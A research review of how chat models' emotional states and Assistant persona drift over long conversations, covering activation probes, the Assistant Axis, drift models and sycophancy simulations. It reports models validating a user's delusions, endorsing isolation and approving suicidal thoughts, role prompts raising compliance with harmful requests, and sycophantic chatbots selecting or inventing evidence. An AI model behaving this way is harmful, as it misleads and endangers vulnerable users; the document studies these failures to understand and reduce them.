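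The team saw something like this with two versions of a user's message about planning an anniversary party. The versions were identical except that the marriage had been going "really good" lately in one and "really hard" in the other. Later layers carried this difference into the cheerful description of the party, and it became very pronounced just before the reply. In other tests, a word such as "her" that referred back to one person reactivated that person's emotion and not the other person's.

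*Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that Llama 3.1 8B's representation of emotion also changed from sentence to sentence as the model read short stories. Sofroniew and colleagues report that when Claude writes a story, the emotion directions follow the character's emotion and may return to Claude's own at the end.

A chatbot may therefore stay gloomy after the user has cheered up because it is still attending to its own despairing lines. The search can't fully rule out a lasting internal state, though, because simple classifiers could miss the form in which it is stored.

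### From one reply to fifty turns

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how long a user's emotion remains detectable in a model's activations during a reply. They collected about 400,000 Reddit comments and synthetic messages and used a language model to label each as neutral or as one of six emotions. Then they had two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, write replies of up to 512 tokens, and tested whether a probe could identify the user's original emotion from the activations at different points in the reply.

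The user's emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. But the models rarely answered anger with anger. Without a system prompt, only 18 percent of Qwen's replies and 16 percent of Llama's replies to angry messages were angry. Sad messages got sad replies about half the time. The models could therefore retain information about a user's anger without expressing anger themselves.

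The probe may partly be detecting the user's emotion from the wording of the reply, since a phrase like "I understand why you're furious" reveals what the user felt. The labels aren't fully reliable either. Zhang and Zhong give "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of a sad message, but it is hard to read as sad.

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) seems at first to contradict them, because anger weakened the most in its experiment. The experiment measured how closely 200 user messages and Llama 3.2 3B's replies aligned with the direction for the user's emotion, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. On average, alignment fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. The drop was 0.269 for "furious" and 0.229 for "angry", while alignment with "grateful" rose by 0.070.

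The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. A probe can detect that the user is angry from any trace of that information, including an apology, whereas alignment with the "angry" direction measures how angry the reply is. Bollepally and colleagues call the drop "drift", but they compare one message with one short reply, so in this report's terms they measure matching. Their system prompt also told the model to act as a medical assistant, which probably made it calmer.

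None of these experiments shows what happens after fifty turns. The tests of Claude's replies and both studies of smaller models used short prompts. A network that separates the speakers' emotions well after one sad message might do so less reliably when the transcript contains dozens of them, along with its own increasingly sad replies.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested something closer to a long conversation. It found that models expressed more distress as users rejected their answers turn after turn with messages such as "No, that's not right". When the user wrote only "Continue" or "Okay", frustration scores stayed flat, at about 1.7 on impossible puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary requests. So neither a longer conversation nor an unsolved task was enough to cause the distress.

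But those models were reacting to criticism of their own work, not to a user's sadness. To test for contagion, an experimenter could have a user despair for fifty turns and then recover, while recording the present-speaker and other-speaker "sad" directions during the replies. If the present-speaker reading stayed high while the other-speaker reading fell, the Assistant would be expressing a sadness that the user no longer had.

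## Which conversations pull a model away from its Assistant persona?

Most of the emotion experiments described so far used one message and one reply. Lu and colleagues followed conversations of up to 15 turns and measured how far each reply was from the model's default persona, which covers more than emotion. Models tended to move away from that persona when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI, and mostly stayed close to it when users wanted help with code or a draft.

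### How 275 roles become one axis

To build a scale for measuring how far a model departs from its Assistant persona, the researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 human and non-human roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, telling a model to play it. The researchers gave these prompts to three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and asked the same 240 questions in every role. For example, "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" should get different answers from a diplomatic character and an acerbic one.

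An LLM judge sorted the 1,200 answers for each role by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The team discarded the last group and averaged the activations over the answers in each of the other two, so one role could yield two vectors. Dropping groups with fewer than ten answers left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. To get the default activation, the team also collected 1,200 answers from each model without a role.

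The team used principal component analysis to find the main lines along which the role vectors vary in activation space. The first line, which captures the most variation, was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default persona was only 3 percent of the way in from the most extreme role at the consultants' end. On the next nine lines, it was somewhere in the middle.

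In these networks' representations, the largest difference between characters is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. This may be partly due to the list of 275 roles, which included many fantastical beings. A list of only office workers might have produced a different result.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

axis = average default activation − average of the fully played roles

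In a network with only two numbers per token, the default activation might be (5, 2), and three roles might have activations of (4, 2) for a consultant, (0, 4) for a bard and (−1, 0) for a ghost. The roles average (1, 2). Subtracting that average from the default gives the axis, (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Projecting an activation onto this axis gives its first number, so the default scores 5, the consultant 4, the bard 0 and the ghost −1.

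The main line through these three roles is about (0.96, 0.29), close to the axis but not identical. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the axis as the main line itself, or first principal component, but Lu's subtraction produces a separate direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. At the middle layer of each real model, the similarity between the axis and the main line was above 0.71. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because another model's main line might not be related to the Assistant.

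### What the axis does

To test whether a direction that separates characters also influences which character a model plays, the team gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and steered them away from the default. Without steering, Qwen identified itself as a language model when asked its name, even when its prompt told it to be a debugger. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma usually adopted non-human identities. With very strong steering, models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

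Steering models toward the Assistant persona significantly reduced harmful answers to a set of 1,100 prompts that asked them to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to these prompts between 65 and 89 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent when the harmful question came without a character. With steering, they often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

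The team also tested the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They steered each model along the axis taken from its chat version and had it complete sentences such as "My job is to". With steering toward the Assistant, more completions sounded like a therapist or consultant, and fewer expressed a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" also used words like "friendly" and "helpful" more often.

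In the base models, at least, therapist characters fall toward the Assistant end of the scale. If the Assistant persona builds on such characters, sounding like a professional therapist in an emotional conversation doesn't by itself mean that a chatbot is leaving that persona.

For Gemma, the researchers also repeated the principal component analysis on the base model, and its main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. But the comparison isn't fully independent, because the base model was reading answers the chat model had written. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such directions exist before post-training. It studies OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish copies saved during training. Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 percent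 of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. However, the paper doesn't trace the Assistant Axis itself, and the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

### Four kinds of conversation

In the drift experiment, Lu's team used language models to simulate users. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, so that the results wouldn't depend on how one model behaves in that role. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI.

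The researchers wrote five simulated users for each domain and generated 20 topics for each. One therapy user was a graduate student who confided in chatbots late at night about perfectionism and fear of failure. One philosophy user was a media artist who treated the chatbot as a partner in building imaginary worlds. Each user had 100 conversations per domain with each chat model, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The chat models had no system prompt.

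For each turn, the team averaged the activations from each model's replies across all conversations in a domain and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. The models drifted slightly but generally stayed in their normal range in coding and writing conversations, and ended up much further from the default in therapy and philosophy. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, although the details varied. Llama moved furthest in philosophy, and Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

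What the user asks the model to do seems to matter more than whether the user is upset. Philosophy conversations pulled models away from their default persona even though the media artist was playful and speculative. Coding and writing conversations didn't, though some of those users were under considerable stress, including a student with a homework problem and no time left to ask a teaching assistant, and an editor with three hours until a print deadline.

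The experiment isn't a clean test of that idea, because the simulated users were told to share their feelings only when it would get them better help, so the editor may never have mentioned feeling anxious. To separate the effects of topic and emotion, an experimenter could have the same user ask for the same edit calmly in one conversation and in tears in another.

The simulated users were also told that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. All four domains shared this instruction, so it can't alone explain why they differed. But it is easier to provoke a chatbot by asking about its inner life than by asking about a bug, so the instruction may have made the differences larger. People inspected all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably don't behave quite like real ones.

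The averages also don't show whether a gradual fall came from every conversation drifting a little or from a few drifting a lot.

### What the latest message predicts

The team next grouped 15,000 individual user messages by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The table shows which kinds of message came before the replies closest to the default persona, and which came before those furthest from it.

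| Replies near the default followed | Replies far from the default followed |
|---|---|
| Limited tasks, such as writing a checklist | Pressure to drop a "routine" and reflect on itself |
| Technical questions, for example about eigenvalues | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a draft | Requests for a specific voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one |
| Practical questions about how to do something | Emotional disclosures, such as hands shaking in a pottery class |

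By this account, the chatbot should drift from its Assistant persona when the job-seeker writes "nobody will ever hire me again" and return to it when they ask "can you shorten my cover letter?"

The regression described at the start also used these embeddings. It predicted a reply's position on the axis well (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² was 0.10).

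It may seem odd that a message could predict where a reply lands but not how far it moved. But this is roughly what one would expect from a model with no memory, whose position depends only on the latest message plus some random variation. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, and the regression used only the later one. If r is the correlation between the positions that successive messages predict, then

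R² for change = R²(1 − r)² / (2(1 − rR²))

where R² on the right is the figure for position. Suppose that figure is 0.65, about the middle of the range. If successive messages had nothing in common (r = 0), R² for the change would be 0.325. But people usually stay on a subject, so r should be well above zero, and at r = 0.55 the result is 0.10.

The low figure is therefore evidence against the idea that each emotional message moves the model a fixed step away from its default, but each reply's position could still depend partly on the position of the reply before. Suppose half of it carried over. In a conversation that stayed on one subject, the position would soon settle at a level typical of that subject. The latest message would still predict the position well, but the position would change little between replies, leaving little change to predict.

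The high figure for position also calls for caution. The regression pooled all four domains, and coding messages are very different from confessions of loneliness, so it could do fairly well just by using the message to identify the domain and predicting that domain's average position. Running the regression on the therapy conversations alone would show how much the particular message matters within them.

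The user's message also depends partly on the chatbot's earlier replies, so some of the effect attributed to the message in the regression may come from those replies. A better test would add the previous reply's position to the regression. If that improved the prediction beyond what the latest message already explains, it would be evidence that something carries over from one reply to the next.

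Anthropic's public summary says that emotional and philosophical conversations cause models to "steadily drift away" from their Assistant persona. But a model without memory, like the mirror in the earlier table, could produce the same averages if its users' messages gradually became more intimate or probing.

In one conversation, the latest message affected how far Qwen moved from its Assistant persona, and earlier messages may have too. A prompt cast Qwen as an information broker who dealt in insider trading, which moved it far from its default. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward the default when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several such explanations, Qwen was back in its normal range. It then refused to help get a fake passport in half of the reruns, whereas earlier it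 had consistently given unethical information. Because recovery took several ordinary questions, the role seems to have had some lasting effect, though this is a single example with an explicit role in the context.

### Is departure dangerous?

Leaving the default persona isn't harmful in itself. For example, a user might ask the model to play a pirate. To test whether it makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions, creating 2,750 opening exchanges at different positions on the axis. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, such as asking for ransomware attack strategies, and recorded how often the model complied.

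The further an opening reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model then complied with harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in compliance. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. Compliance also depended on the role, and the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

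These positions came from explicit role prompts, not from conversations that had drifted. The prompt was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so a model told to play a demon may have complied to stay in character. The steering results are better evidence that position itself matters, because the researchers changed the activations while keeping the prompts the same. But a request for ransomware tips is very different from a lonely user's need for someone to disagree with them. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot that has come to share a user's despair will be more willing to help with crimes, or that a chatbot's willingness to help with crimes predicts how it will respond to a despairing user.

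The case studies come closer to that situation. In each one, a person or a language model played a vulnerable user, and the tested model's position on the axis fell as the conversation went on.

In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen first said it wasn't aware in the way the user was. The user kept insisting that there was more to it, and later mentioned that their relatives were worried about them. By then Qwen was reassuring the user that they weren't losing touch with reality, and it called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

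The conversation that ended with "I will be with you forever" began with the user saying they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a listener who would never judge, then supported the user's plan to withdraw from ordinary life. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama's behavior changed in a similar way with a user who was becoming attached to it. It first described its purpose as providing assistance, later claimed never to have met anyone like the user, and finally responded approvingly when the user expressed suicidal thoughts.

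When Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations while keeping the activations within a normal range, the replies became safer, which suggests that leaving that range contributed to the harm. But they chose these conversations to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

### Moving away without moving closer

The models in these conversations didn't all become more like their users. In the consciousness conversation, Qwen adopted the user's belief. With the isolated user, it endorsed their withdrawal but became a devoted companion rather than taking on their fear. The axis measures both changes as departures from the Assistant persona but can't distinguish between them.

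The main limitation of the Assistant Axis for studying drift toward a user is that it measures how far a model has moved from its Assistant persona but not where it has moved to. In the two-number network, a despairing friend at (1, 4) and a serene mystic at (1, −3) would both score 1, because the axis ignores the second number. In the real Qwen, the third principal component seems to run from empathetic roles, such as caregiver and counsellor, to blunt ones, such as hacker and robot. So part of a change in a model's warmth can lie along a different direction from the Assistant Axis.

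The axis could also miss a model that does drift toward the user's emotional frame. A chatbot might agree that nobody will hire the job-seeker and list the reasons, while still sounding professional. The invented readings below show both problems.

| Chatbot | Position on the axis, first to last reply | Sadness of its replies | Agrees that nobody will hire the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despairing friend | 10 → 4 | 1 → 7 | Increasingly |
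| Serene mystic | 10 → 4 | 1 → 1 | No |
| Agreeable professional | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | Increasingly |

If the user's sadness stays at 8 throughout, only the despairing friend comes close to sharing their mood. The agreeable professional adopts the user's belief, but this barely changes its position on the axis.

To show convergence, researchers would have to measure the mood, style and beliefs of both the user and the model, and find that the gap between them shrinks. They could measure the model's mood during its replies using Sofroniew's present-speaker directions.

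A shrinking gap between the model's emotional tone and the user's isn't enough to show that the model is drifting toward the user, because a model that becomes gloomy in every long conversation would also move closer to a gloomy user. An experimenter should therefore keep the topic the same and vary the user's emotion, for example by having a sad, an angry and an elated user each discuss losing a job. If the model drifts toward its user, its replies should move in a different direction in each conversation and end up closer to that user's tone than to the other two users'. If it leaves its default persona in the same way regardless of the user, its replies should end up with much the same tone in all three conversations.

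Some tools track more than distance from the default Assistant persona. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a chat interface that measures several named traits from a model's activations after each turn and highlights the one that has changed most. It could show, for example, that a model had become more romantic after a user mentioned being lonely. That wouldn't establish convergence unless the user was being romantic too.

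### Other languages and other models

The three models in Lu's study were far from the frontier even when the team tested them, and none used reasoning (the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode). Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of proprietary models, so much of the evidence on those models comes from their replies.

For the same three models, the axis is easy to reproduce in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen from just 30 roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. In 30 other languages, the similarity to their English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation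 probably doesn't explain the difference, though nobody checked the machine translations.

The English axis could mislead anyone who uses it to detect drift in another language. In all 30 languages, Qwen's default replies fell below the lower limit that Lu and colleagues used for its normal range in English. A chatbot speaking Swahili would seem to have left its Assistant persona before the user had said anything emotional. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing each reply with the model's starting point in the same language, but Yoo and colleagues didn't test how the models' positions change during conversations.

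The finding that coding keeps models steady may not extend to longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied the replies of 23 models from ten organisations, including reasoning models, during long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Knowing a model's family or whether it was a reasoning model wasn't enough to predict how much it drifted. These results suggest that a practical topic won't keep every model in its default persona indefinitely. They don't directly contradict Lu's result, because a coding agent's session can be much longer than 15 turns, and a change in tone isn't the same as a change in position on the axis.

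Personal conversation doesn't always cause the most drift. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies marked as drift rose from 3 percent at the start to a peak of 38 percent about two thirds of the way through. In sessions on social wellness, it didn't exceed 11 percent in any tenth of the session. The study classified drift mainly as functional or boundary drift, so it wasn't measuring distance from a default persona. An assistant meant to chat about someone's social life can presumably do so without leaving its role.

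Unlike Lu's experiment, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) checked whether the users had changed as well as the chatbot, using four weeks of companion conversations with GPT-4.1, a proprietary model. The mix of users' vulnerable states stayed about the same from week to week, but GPT-4.1 pushed back more. The share of its replies offering what the study calls "corrective friction" rose from 2.9 to 6.0 percent, according to a second set of labels by Claude Opus 4.8. So a chatbot's behaviour can shift over weeks of emotional conversations without becoming more accommodating. The users may still have contributed to the shift, because people in the same broad state could have disclosed more in the later weeks.

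## Does drift grow with every turn?

Lu's conversations stopped after 15 turns, but people sometimes talk to a chatbot for hundreds. Those 15 turns would show almost all of the drift if it levels off after ten, but only a small part of it if every turn moves the model a little further from its usual persona.

Researchers have proposed four accounts of what happens as a conversation gets longer. Most are not based on emotional conversations, so applying them to a despairing user often takes some inference.

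| Account | What happens in a long conversation | Tested on emotional conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Fading instructions | The system prompt loses influence, so the model departs further from it | No |
| Levelling off | Departure grows at first, then settles at a stable level | No |
| Recurring states | The model settles into a style typical of that model | No, only on debates between models |
| Mutual reinforcement | User and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs | Partly, on paranoia and delusions |

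### Fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. (This is separate from the Reddit study, whose first author is also named Li.) They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the chatbot. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be very happy and respond with lots of joy.

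To measure drift, the researchers went back to each round and had the chatbot answer a fixed test question in place of the user's message. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. Because the test question stayed the same, any trend in the scores had to come from the earlier conversation. The experiment therefore tests whether drift accumulates, which few of the emotional studies do.

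Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, the chatbot gradually stopped following its instructions. It also began to follow the instructions given to the user, although it had seen only the user's messages. A chatbot talking to a joyful user might therefore become more joyful. But the results combine instructions about mood with others about language, answer format and facts to memorise, so they don't show how readily a mood spreads.

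Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. As the model generates each token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the context. If a head weighted them all equally, the system prompt's share would shrink with every added token. A 100-token prompt would get a quarter of the attention in a 400-token context and a tenth in a 1,000-token one.

In Llama 2 7B, the share stayed nearly flat while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the user's text dilutes the instructions, because it introduces new directions while the chatbot's own words stay close to those set by its prompt.

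The evidence that this dilution causes drift is weaker. The researchers measured drift in the 70B model and attention in the 7B one, and they note that they showed only that the two occur together. They then tried boosting the system prompt's share of attention by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.50, and 0.04 becomes 0.20.

This made the chatbot follow its instructions better, so attention to the prompt does seem to matter. But early in the conversation the boost worked better than repeating the system prompt, and later it worked worse. If fading attention were the main problem, restoring it should help most in the later rounds. Perhaps it didn't because the prompt's share of attention still falls even when boosted, from 0.50 to 0.20 in the example.

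Later studies show that fading attention to instructions can't fully explain drift. Lu's chat models moved away from their default persona even though they had no system prompt. That persona comes from the model's weights, so there were no written instructions to fade. Fading attention is more relevant to an app whose developer relies on a system prompt to keep a companion calm. Even there, eight rounds is a poor guide to current models, because Llama 2 could process only about 4,000 tokens at once and some newer models can process over a million.

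### A push and a pull

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenge the idea that drift keeps growing. They had a model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, read the same conversation and compared the probabilities that each gave to possible next tokens. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. They describe its change from one turn to the next with this equation:

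D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t. The function g is the systematic change, which depends on how far the model has already moved. The term η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal.

Suppose each turn pushes the model away by 0.10, while its training and the original goal pull it back by 25 percent of its current distance, D. Without randomness or reminders, the distance changes by 0.10 − 0.25 × D each turn. It stops changing when the push and pull are equal, at 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40. Halving the push to 0.05 would halve that distance to 0.20.

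| Turn | Push 0.10, pull 25% | Push 0.05, pull 25% | Push 0.10, no pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

After five turns, the first and third columns look fairly similar. By the twentieth, one model has stopped drifting and the other is five times as far away. Researchers who run only a short experiment can therefore easily mistake drift that is levelling off for drift that will continue.

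Dongre's team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B on two tasks. In one, the models had to repeatedly rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for an increasingly casual style, so a model that did what the user asked counted as drifting. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing.

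In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. An LLM judge's ratings of how well replies fit the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale.

These results are good evidence against steady growth over ten turns, but weaker evidence for a pull. To estimate the pull in the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each change in divergence from the current divergence. A pull of 25 percent would give a slope of −0.25. Most of the fitted slopes were near −1, so the next divergence hardly depends on the current one. A model with no memory, whose divergence varies randomly around a fixed level, would also produce a slope near −1.

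The slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders was −2.4. A pull that strong would overshoot further each turn, so a model 1 unit above its stable level would land 1.4 below it and then 2.1 above. Eight turns were probably too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also report that reminders consistently lowered the stable level, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

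The measure could also miss drift in emotional conversations. Both models read the same messages, so if GPT-4.1 and the tested model became equally gloomy with a gloomy user, the divergence between them would stay flat. To detect it, an experimenter would need a fixed comparison, such as each model's answer to the same question in a fresh chat.

If the account carries over, the user's despair would be the push, and the chatbot's gloom would depend mainly on the strength of that despair. If a user stayed equally sad for a hundred turns, the replies would be about as gloomy at turn 100 as at turn 20. Lu's message regression is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with a model that has no memory and therefore no push or pull.

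### The habits of different models

Even if drift levels off, the equation doesn't predict what the model will be like by then. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* suggests that this depends partly on the model. In its experiments, pairs of language models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models.

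The researchers converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences would mostly reflect style and behaviour. When models talked to their own copies, different models' replies started out similar but moved apart over the turns. Each model tended to end in its own region of the embedding space, which the researchers call an attractor. They saw the same pattern when the models had no assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

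Their score for how well these regions are separated is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and the researchers treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models whose replies overlapped completely and had the same spread would score 2, and four of the models scored lower.

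When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each talked to itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash didn't move closer.

The models also differed in how far they moved toward their partners. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 and Claude Haiku to 0.27. These figures are probably too high. If a model's debate with itself ended unusually far from the partner, almost any other ending would look like movement toward the partner, even if the two had ignored each other. The difference between the models is more informative than the exact distances.

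All the models also moved sideways, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the same scale. Some of this could be ordinary variation between replies, but the movement means talking to a partner didn't simply blend the two styles.

Some changes were easy to recognise in the text. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. Several models' opinions became more neutral whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. When no sides were assigned, the models settled at different levels of support and didn't become steadily more extreme.

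The study also discusses a more emotional example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In over 90 percent of conversations between two copies of the model, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols, a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". This may be because each copy reflected the other's positive tone back slightly more strongly. Neither copy had a troubled user to respond to, so a model's own habits can apparently be enough to produce an intense mood.

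These findings come from a model talking to a copy of itself, so applying them to ordinary chats with people takes some guesswork. If chatbots have similar habits with people, some apparent drift toward a user may be the chatbot settling into its own style. Comparing sad, angry and elated users, as described earlier, would help tell the two apart.

### When user and chatbot reinforce each other

In the accounts so far, the chatbot drifts, but a conversation can also escalate because the user changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

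In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
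3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

In this model, evidence of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each report of such evidence multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds needs twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99 percent sure of this falsehood, because 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ is only about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130. This takes at least twelve rounds.

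Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 percent and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. With an impartial chatbot, the simulated users almost never became 99 percent sure that vaccines were dangerous. Significantly more did when 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, and half did when all replies were. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that real models were sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time in 2025.

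The simulated chatbot follows the same rule throughout, supporting whatever the user has just said. Like the mirror in the earlier table, it has no lasting mood or opinion, so it doesn't drift. The user's belief grows stronger over the conversation, and the chatbot's replies become more one-sided in response. A reader of the transcript might therefore think the chatbot was gradually adopting the delusion.

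#### Why facts and warnings don't fully prevent it

A chatbot that can't invent evidence does less harm, but it can still choose what to mention. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can find evidence to support them unless both available pieces point to safety. Each piece has a 60 percent chance of pointing to safety, so both do 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the chatbot can support the user the other 64 percent. When the user says vaccines are safe, it has to report evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16 percent of the time.

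Suppose the chatbot always picks the true fact that pleases the user most, and let p be the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous. The chance that its next report is misleading is

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This passes 50 percent when p is about 0.71. So, on average, a user who is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood will become more sure of it, even though every fact they hear is true. In the job-seeker's case, a chatbot could do something similar by mentioning only discouraging news about the job market.

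Chandra's team also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. At first, these users considered every rate equally likely, and they learned about the chatbot and the vaccines at the same time. They were misled much less often. When at least 60 percent of replies were sycophantic, they tended to notice that the chatbot kept agreeing with them and stopped trusting it.

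But at rates between 10 and 50 percent, the chatbot still misled users significantly more often than an impartial one did. Many of the replies were useful at those rates, so ignoring them all would have been a mistake, and users couldn't tell which ones the chatbot had chosen to please them. For these informed users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more misleading than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

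The remaining risk is small for a perfectly rational user. Probability theory implies that, averaged over all the chatbots such a user considers possible, they can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people. Real users are also unlikely to reason this well, so these simulations show the best case for the user.

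#### From simulated to real users

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a similar loop with a single equation. In its simplest form, it is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

H is the logarithm of the odds the user assigns to the delusion being true, so 0 means complete uncertainty. The number a combines how strongly the chatbot echoes the user with how much the chatbot sways the user, and r measures how readily the user reconsiders without the chatbot. The function sinh(H) rises faster than H, so the user's doubts eventually stop the belief from growing.

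If a is less than 2r, the belief always returns to uncertainty, however long the conversation lasts. If a is greater than 2r, the user ends up in one of two stable states, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the user settles at about 83 percent confidence in either the truth or the delusion. Strong outside evidence can move them from one state to the other. The equation shows how such a threshold could arise, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit it to any chats, so it doesn't establish which side of the threshold real users are on.

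Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, tested the loop on a more emotional subject. (Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.) They simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

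Dohnány and colleagues gave the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia from the start. They chose these personas to represent what might develop over a long conversation. The experiment therefore shows that a paranoid-sounding chatbot and a paranoid user can make each other worse, but not that an ordinary chatbot would start to sound paranoid.

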